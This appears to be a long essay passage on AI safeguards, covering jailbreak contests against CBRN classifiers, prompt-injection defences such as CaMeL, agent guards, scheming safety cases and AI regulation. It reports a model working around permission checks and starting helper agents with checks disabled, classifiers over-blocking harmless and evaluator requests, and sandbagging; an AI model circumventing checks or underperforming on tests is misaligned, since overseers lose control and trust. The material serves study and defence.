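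The test resembled a contest. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well, on a checklist of details, as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

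| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

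The clearest result is the drop in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final system. That removes most of the financial excuse for leaving such classifiers out. False refusals are also rare. Anthropic's announcement says the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, but Cunningham and colleagues count all the queries it flagged, harmless or not, so the true rate can be no higher than about 0.05%. Most of the improvement on the 0.38% reported in 2025 didn't come from the new design, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

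The evidence about security is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final system had been as easy to break as the old one, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system during 1,736 hours of testing. But determined testers have got past every version, and experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe.

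### Blocking more than is dangerous

Anthropic relied on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5, a model with dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, to everyone in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers gains only something harmless. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

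Engineers have long built in safety margins. Gutfraind and Bier give the example of lifts and aircraft, which can bear more than the loads anyone expects, and recommend similar margins for AI. But an engineer can calculate how much weight a lift's cable will hold and measure the margin in kilograms. A classifier's margin is a distance on a scale it learned from examples, and no theory predicts how far a clever prompt can move a dangerous request along that scale.

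The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. The company said that the new version would "still generally trigger" for dangerous material but did not report how often it would miss such material, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced safety.

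Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before its release. SC Media reports that a public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on specific tasks. Automated attacks aimed at mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Yet three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor, since weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and flags more harmless coding requests. As in fly-fix-fly, Anthropic quickly fixed a flaw found after release, and the 99% figure covers only that one known technique.

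The margin also hinders outside inspection. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Later versions have kept the same approach. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an even wider margin in cybersecurity, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer the current model to everyone because of strong safeguards in both fields.

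### An opponent who keeps trying

A figure such as "one failure in 10,000 demands" is useful for a reactor's protection system because a burst pipe doesn't search for the one demand that the software handles wrongly. An attacker does. Suppose that a classifier misses one in 10,000 of the attacks in a large and varied test. Somebody who makes 10,000 similar attempts has a

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

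chance of getting through at least once. After that, the average no longer describes the attacker's chances, because the same prompt will probably work again. The attacker can also give it to other people, for whom it will work on the first try.

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is therefore better read as a measure of how much work an attacker needs to do than as the chance that an attack succeeds. The single vulnerability took its finder about 30 hours. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands an expert with tools. But a burglar has to spend those minutes on every safe, whereas a vulnerability that one person finds in 30 hours could let everyone get past the same model's safeguards until the developer notices. Developers can reduce this risk by watching for accounts that keep probing and by fixing vulnerabilities quickly.

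Anthropic's proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much an attacker gains beyond what existing tools offer, how many different tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could learn it. These criteria are sensible for judging a known jailbreak, but they don't include a failure rate and can't bound the risk from jailbreaks nobody has found.

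Adding another layer helps less when it misses the same attacks as the first. If two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both miss one attack in 10,000. If half of the attacks that one misses also get past the other, both miss one in 200, which is fifty times as many. Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots, like the 27 versions of a program that Knight and Leveson tested. An attacker makes this worse by looking for attacks that both miss.

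Cunningham and colleagues measured some of this overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. Two ordinary classifiers tended to rank the exchanges similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. This is good evidence for using different kinds of layer. However, the exchanges were old attacks from a fixed collection, so the measurement can't show how much overlap an attacker could find by targeting the combination directly.

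### A simple controller behind a complex one

Guards with a specification come from control engineering, where the best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. In this design, a simple, well-understood controller takes over from an unverified one while recovery is still possible. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to let engineers install new control software on a running system without trusting that software. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is a version of this design.

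Sha's favourite demonstration was a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. People could submit their own control programs over the internet, and if a bad program let the rod tip too far, the simple controller took over and straightened it. Sha also pointed to the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup based on those of the older 747.

Fable 5's safeguards look rather like a Simplex system, since they redirect a suspicious request from a powerful model to a weaker one. But nobody has verified the weaker model. The decision to switch also depends on a classifier's estimate, whereas in Sha's design engineers can calculate how far the rod may lean before it is too late to switch.

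### Pulling up a fighter jet

About three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when a distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot flew into the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the escape path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes control, flies that path, and then returns control to the pilot.

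Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened too early would itself be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. As a result, the system acts later than almost any pilot would.

In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than sound. The aircraft's automatic recovery system took over below 9,000 feet and pulled out of the dive above 4,000 feet. By the early 2020s, the system had saved at least ten pilots by the manufacturer's count. These cases are more convincing than most accident statistics because the flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading. Some of the pilots might have recovered in time without help, but an unconscious pilot almost certainly would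 not have.

The guarantee covers only collisions with the ground. It relies on an accurate map and an aircraft that can still perform the manoeuvre, and it doesn't protect against other aircraft or bad decisions about where to fly. The system can be so dependable within those limits because it doesn't have to determine why the aircraft is diving.

### Staying where recovery is possible

Control theorists have a general method for building such guards, which they call *safety filters*. They begin with the states that must never occur, then rule out every state from which the system can no longer avoid reaching one. In the earlier rounding-error example, the train needed 218 metres to stop and had 215. It hadn't hit anything yet, but no braking could stop it in time, so a filter has to keep trains out of that state too. The system can always recover from the states that remain. Bloomfield and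 Rushby use the related term *viability domain* for a region of operation in which a system stays safe.

The filter then changes the controller's commands as little as it can while keeping the system inside this set. Suppose that the heater of the tank that must stay below 50 °C can now deliver bursts of any size. One simple rule is to let each burst use up at most half of the remaining distance to the limit:

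permitted heating = the smaller of the request and (50 − T)/2.

At 44 °C the cap is 3 °C, so a request for 2 °C goes through unchanged. At 47 °C the cap is 1.5 °C, so the filter reduces the same request to 1.5 °C. The tank then reaches 48.5 °C, where the cap is 0.75 °C. The temperature can approach 50 °C but never reach it. Control theorists call a quantity like 50 − T a *barrier function*. The proof depends on the same kind of assumptions about the heater and the tank as the earlier verifier's proof.

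Finding the recoverable set is the hard part. A computer can divide up the possible states and check each one, but six quantities with 100 values each already give 10¹² combinations. Engineers can often use a smaller set that they know to be safe, though this causes some unnecessary interventions. A conversation has no such quantities to start from, and a dangerous answer can't be taken back once somebody has read it.

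### Agents that read strangers' messages

An AI agent that handles email or browses the web acts on text from strangers. Some of that text may contain instructions, which a language model cannot reliably distinguish from its owner's. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a *prompt injection*. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but the evidence that this works is again a success rate measured on known attacks.

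CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, limits what injected text can do even when it fools the model. Suppose that the owner writes, "Send Anna the report she asked for in her last message." CaMeL works roughly like this:

1. One language model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program: find Anna's last message, work out which report she wants, fetch it, send it to Anna.
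2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where a step requires reading untrusted text, it calls a separate language model that can extract the name of the report but can't use any tools.
3. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action with consequences, such as sending a message, the software checks the labels against a written policy.

Anna's message can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the message. The message could still name the wrong report, but the policy stops the email if Anna isn't allowed to see that report.

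On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that involve email, banking and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an agent without it completed 84%. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing. The design doesn't suit some requests at all, such as "Do whatever my boss asks in this email", because the steps have to come from the email.

The guarantee covers where data goes and which actions the agent takes. It doesn't ensure that the answers are true, since a misleading web page can still lead to a false summary. Somebody also has to write the policies. Progent, a 2025 system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, lets developers specify which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. In tests on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. A language model can draft the policies, which saves work. Progent enforces these policies just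 as strictly, but they may be wrong.

### An agent with an approved address list

Consider a small accountancy firm whose agent reads the inbox and sends replies. Its owner adds a guard with one rule. If R is the set of all recipients of a message, including hidden copies, and A is the list of approved addresses, the guard sends the message only if

R ⊆ A,

meaning that everybody in R is also in A. An ordinary program of a few dozen lines can check this, and an engineer could prove that it never sends a message to anyone outside the list. A stranger may persuade the agent completely that it should send him the clients' tax records, and the guard will still stop the email.

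The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to send information out, such as a web browser or calendar invitations, that the mail server doesn't forward messages elsewhere, and that the agent can't edit the list. The last assumption needs care because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with their permission checks disabled, to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The owner should therefore keep the list on a separate system that the agent can't access.

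Even if all of this holds, a good deal of harm remains:

| What the agent tries to do | What the guard does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send tax records to a stranger | Blocks it | Harm prevented |
| Send one client's salary figures to another client | Allows it | Confidential data leaks |
| Tell the bookkeeper to pay a false invoice | Allows it | The firm may lose money |
| Give a client the wrong tax deadline | Allows it | The client may be fined |
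| Forget to answer a client | Has nothing to check | The client may be fined |
| Reply to a new customer | Blocks it | The firm may lose business |

The owner could approve new addresses by hand. If the firm sends 200 messages a day and a tenth go to new addresses, she would make 20 decisions a day. After a few weeks she may approve addresses without checking them, like the hospital doctor who signs drafts without reading them.

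Labels like CaMeL's would catch more. If the salary figures were labeled as visible to only one client, the guard could stop them from reaching another. If the account number on the invoice were labeled as coming from a stranger's email, the guard could ask the owner before passing it on, though it would also ask when a supplier really had changed banks. But no label identifies a wrong deadline, and a guard that checks outgoing messages can't detect that the agent failed to write one. The owner could catch the unanswered client with a separate reminder after three days, because someone had foreseen that hazard and it is easy to measure.

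### What a guard has to be able to see

A guard can succeed when the harm is visible at the boundary it monitors and when checking for the harm is easier than building a system that avoids it on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where a result is difficult to construct but simpler to check. The address list and the F-16 meet both conditions. Flying an F-16 well is hard, but comparing its path with a map is much easier. Catching a wrong tax deadline fails the second condition, because a program that could reliably check the agent's tax advice would need nearly as much knowledge of tax law as the agent. Dangerous biology fails both, because the harm depends on the reader, and telling a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon maker's can take an expert.

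The check also has to finish in time. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a slower, more thorough checking model, alongside a conversation instead of making the user wait. The result can help OpenAI find and ban a dangerous user, but it may come too late to stop an answer. A delay of a few seconds matters much less for actions such as payments.

Many rules that people write for their agents have no guard to enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the instruction files that programmers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them. An automated count had put the share at 16.6%, but human reviewers rejected many of the controls it had matched to rules. Programmers could write their own guards for some of the remaining rules. Until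 they do, whether the agent follows those rules depends on its training.

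## Whether the institutions behind safe engineering can be copied

Programmers can write guards for their coding agents, but usually nobody requires them to. Builders of missiles, metros and reactors often had less choice. The US Air Force wrote a safety programme into the Minuteman contract, RATP wanted its suppliers to use the B method on Line 14, and Canada's nuclear regulator held back Darlington's licence until Ontario Hydro had checked the plant's software. Chip makers turned to proof without such an order, after Intel's expensive Pentium error. Costly methods mostly spread when a customer, a regulator or a large loss made it more expensive to do without them. AI developers will probably need similar pressure in most cases.

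### Piper Alpha

British oil companies had to adopt safety cases after the deadliest accident in offshore oil history. On 6 July 1988, flammable liquid leaked on the Piper Alpha platform during maintenance on a pump and its safety valve. The resulting explosion disabled the control room, and the power soon failed. The crew had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual starting, and nobody could reach them. Two neighbouring platforms kept producing while their managers waited for orders from shore, and gas pipelines burst in the heat. The disaster killed 167 people. Two years earlier, a report for the platform's operator, Occidental, had warned that a fire fed by those pipelines would be almost impossible to fight.

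At the time, the Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and offshore safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's reliance on narrow, detailed rules had held back offshore safety by "many years", according to The Independent.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. A new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, took over offshore safety, and every platform and drilling rig needed a safety case. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the division's head, explains the change. Since 1984, chemical plants had been required only to give the regulator certain information, whereas an offshore company now had to demonstrate that it had found every hazard that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risk to the lowest level "reasonably practicable".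 It could leave out a precaution only if it showed that the cost was out of proportion to the risk. HSE then had to accept or reject the case. Some people it consulted objected to formal acceptance because the rules on land didn't go that far.

After November 1995, no offshore installation could legally operate without an accepted safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost to the industry at £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of that year. HSE examined thirteen safety cases that gave enough figures to estimate the risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths on those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70%.

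These figures are calculated risks, not counts of accidents, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. HSE was also judging its own rules, though it acknowledged that other changes since the fire had contributed. What inspectors demanded is more convincing evidence. By March 1995 they had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, companies installed new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes.

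This required a regulator with enough staff to read the cases closely. Barrell's division started with about 100 people in April 1991, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The railways and the armed forces also used safety cases, with less success. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board were killed. The aircraft's design had made such a fire possible for decades, and Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks.

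*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, examined the Nimrod's safety case in detail. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", according to the summary reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, describes what went wrong. The original manufacturers had written the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped write it, and few people there knew it existed. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the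 fire started.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process instead of whether the argument was right. A rail accident inquiry had made much the same criticisms several years earlier.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He proposed shorter "risk cases", which the regulator or the services would write and maintain instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the crews who flew and repaired the aircraft. According to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up an independent military airworthiness authority.

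The AI equivalent of those crews might be hospital staff who use a model to draft discharge notes. But the existing safety cases for the most capable models come from the companies that make the models.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm this way when used inside the company. Let S stand for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic awareness of its own situation. The argument was roughly:

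1. A scheming AI needs both S and A to cause severe harm.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S or lacks A.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the first two claims are true. Six outside reviewers tested those claims in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They came from a governance group, a university and an AI safety organisation, and each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop. They looked for reasons to doubt each step, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the safety case was inadequate. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft.

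The published case left out much of what the reviewers wanted. It didn't define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. It didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They found no published hazard analysis of the kind engineers would expect.

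The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's first claim, that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. One of their main examples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. The other, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, is weaker because the loss of about $460 million falls below their own threshold. Both cases show that one bad change can do enormous damage before anybody stops it, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur would escape notice.

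DeepMind based the second claim on tests of the model. The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities in those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The case was also likely to go out of date quickly, because developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence it relied on. For example, they want models to understand their situation better because that usually makes them more useful.

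Barrett and colleagues judged what may have been a research paper by the standard for a deployment decision, and DeepMind may have had more evidence than it published. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and blamed the gaps on the state of the field. Their review is still a good argument for outside scrutiny, because a small team with almost no access found problems that would matter to anyone relying on the case. The reviewers could not make DeepMind fix those problems, whereas HSE's inspectors could have kept a platform shut.

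### What the law requires now

By late 2026, AI developers had some legal duties to assess catastrophic risks, but much less to prove before release than aircraft makers.

| | Airliners | EU's AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The regulator certifies the design | The developer sends the regulator a report on the model | The developer publishes a report on the model | The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days |
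| Outside testing | The regulator oversees it, though often through the manufacturer's own staff | Usually required under the code | The developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Government testing, officially voluntary |
| Power to stop the product | Yes | Yes, after release | No, only fines | No general licence, but the government has used export controls |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is the closest to a safety-case rule. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that signs the code must set out in advance which risks it would find unacceptable, then explain in a report why the risks from each model are acceptable. It must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a developer that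 doesn't sign must comply in another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn. But a developer doesn't need approval before selling a model.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must follow what they publish. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each. The law doesn't limit how much risk a model may pose, so a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

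The federal framework is harder to classify. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump called it voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

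That description is fair about the government's power, since a company that has watched a rival withdraw its best models may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" test. But an aircraft maker can read the rules its design has to meet. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the AI framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

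### Who investigates when something goes wrong

After an air crash, the investigators usually belong to neither the manufacturer nor the regulator, so they can criticise both. US law also keeps their official reports out of lawsuits for damages, so they can focus on finding causes rather than assigning blame. Neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 creates an independent investigator like this for AI. Anthropic itself investigated the 2026 break-ins by its Claude models. It deserves credit for publishing its findings and later correcting them, but another company might have published nothing.

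Developers do have to report some incidents. Under the EU code, a first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It mostly counts something as an incident only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Claude break-ins probably fell outside this definition. People in aviation learned a great deal from near misses, and a law that covers few of them will leave out much of what developers could learn from one another.

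SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. After Piper Alpha, Britain similarly made it unlawful to dismiss offshore safety representatives for doing their job. NASA's reporting system goes further by encouraging pilots to admit their own mistakes. AI developers would need a comparable assurance that their reports of near misses won't be used against them in court.

Lawsuits can also make carelessness expensive. A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product for which a manufacturer can be liable. But compensation comes after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The prospect of a large payout was not enough to make the Piper Alpha platform safe, and Occidental and its insurers later paid $220 million to the survivors and the families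 of the dead.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating the most capable models as the FAA regulates aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent evaluators and for government power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the plan needed, including organisations to carry out assessments, did not yet exist.

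Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block dangerous training as well as release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, and Parekh (2026) reports that it applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

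Giving a regulator power over training would go beyond what the FAA does, since a manufacturer may build an aircraft before it is certified. The additional power makes sense if a model can do harm inside the company developing it, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case feared.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already dismissed the alarm about AI as a political ploy. He also objected that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

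Amodei would answer the second point by saying that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why its chief executive should help to set the pace.

A company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. American aviation businesses thought people wouldn't trust flying without federal regulation, so they lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft. A law's details are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. Rules that only a very large company can afford to follow would support Sacks's charge of capture, and SB 53 reduces that risk by reserving its heaviest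 duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 737 MAX shows another kind of capture, in which a regulator depends on the manufacturer's own employees to judge its product. Evaluators inside AI companies could end up in the same position as those employees unless somebody else pays them and they can publish what they find.

### Can reviewers keep up?

An oil platform may operate for decades, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. By the time the review of DeepMind's case appeared in April 2026, Google had already replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Careful review could still be fast enough, because these reviewers were working part-time. Six people each gave one day a week for thirteen weeks, so they could have finished in thirteen working days if they had worked full-time. That would fit within the federal framework's 30 days, although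 it would cover only one round of questions about one kind of harm.

AI can now speed up reviews by helping to write safety cases, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that such documents may look coherent even if nobody understands them. The Nimrod's safety case, written without AI, had much the same problem. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, predict what would happen if something changed, and challenge the weak points. They have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

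A general-purpose model also has many more uses than a platform. Companies that build products on it need reliable evidence about the model itself, but the same researchers found that developers don't currently supply safety cases for this purpose. One published jailbreak can also undermine a safety argument that was sound the day before. A safety case for a model therefore needs to state what would invalidate it, and somebody has to keep checking for those conditions.

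Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight-test engineer, sees a partial solution in how test pilots work. They start with a short flight in the conditions the designers understand best, then move towards the aircraft's limits step by step. Regulators could similarly allow a new model into low-risk uses first. O'Connor admits that an AI's limits are much harder to map than an aircraft's, and a model whose weights are public can't be kept to the approved uses.

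Like Ontario Hydro and AECL, other industries resisted outside control at first, and rules often came only after a disaster. Barrell traces Britain's rules for chemical plants to an explosion at Flixborough that killed 28 workers in 1974, and its first major offshore safety law to the collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem. But Canada's regulator insisted on checking Darlington's software before any accident there, so governments don't always have to wait for one. They need people who can judge the evidence, though, and hiring and training them takes time. Britain took more than seven years after the Piper Alpha fire to finish bringing in its offshore regime, even with the shock of the disaster and the government's full support, as Baily (1996) recounts in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.
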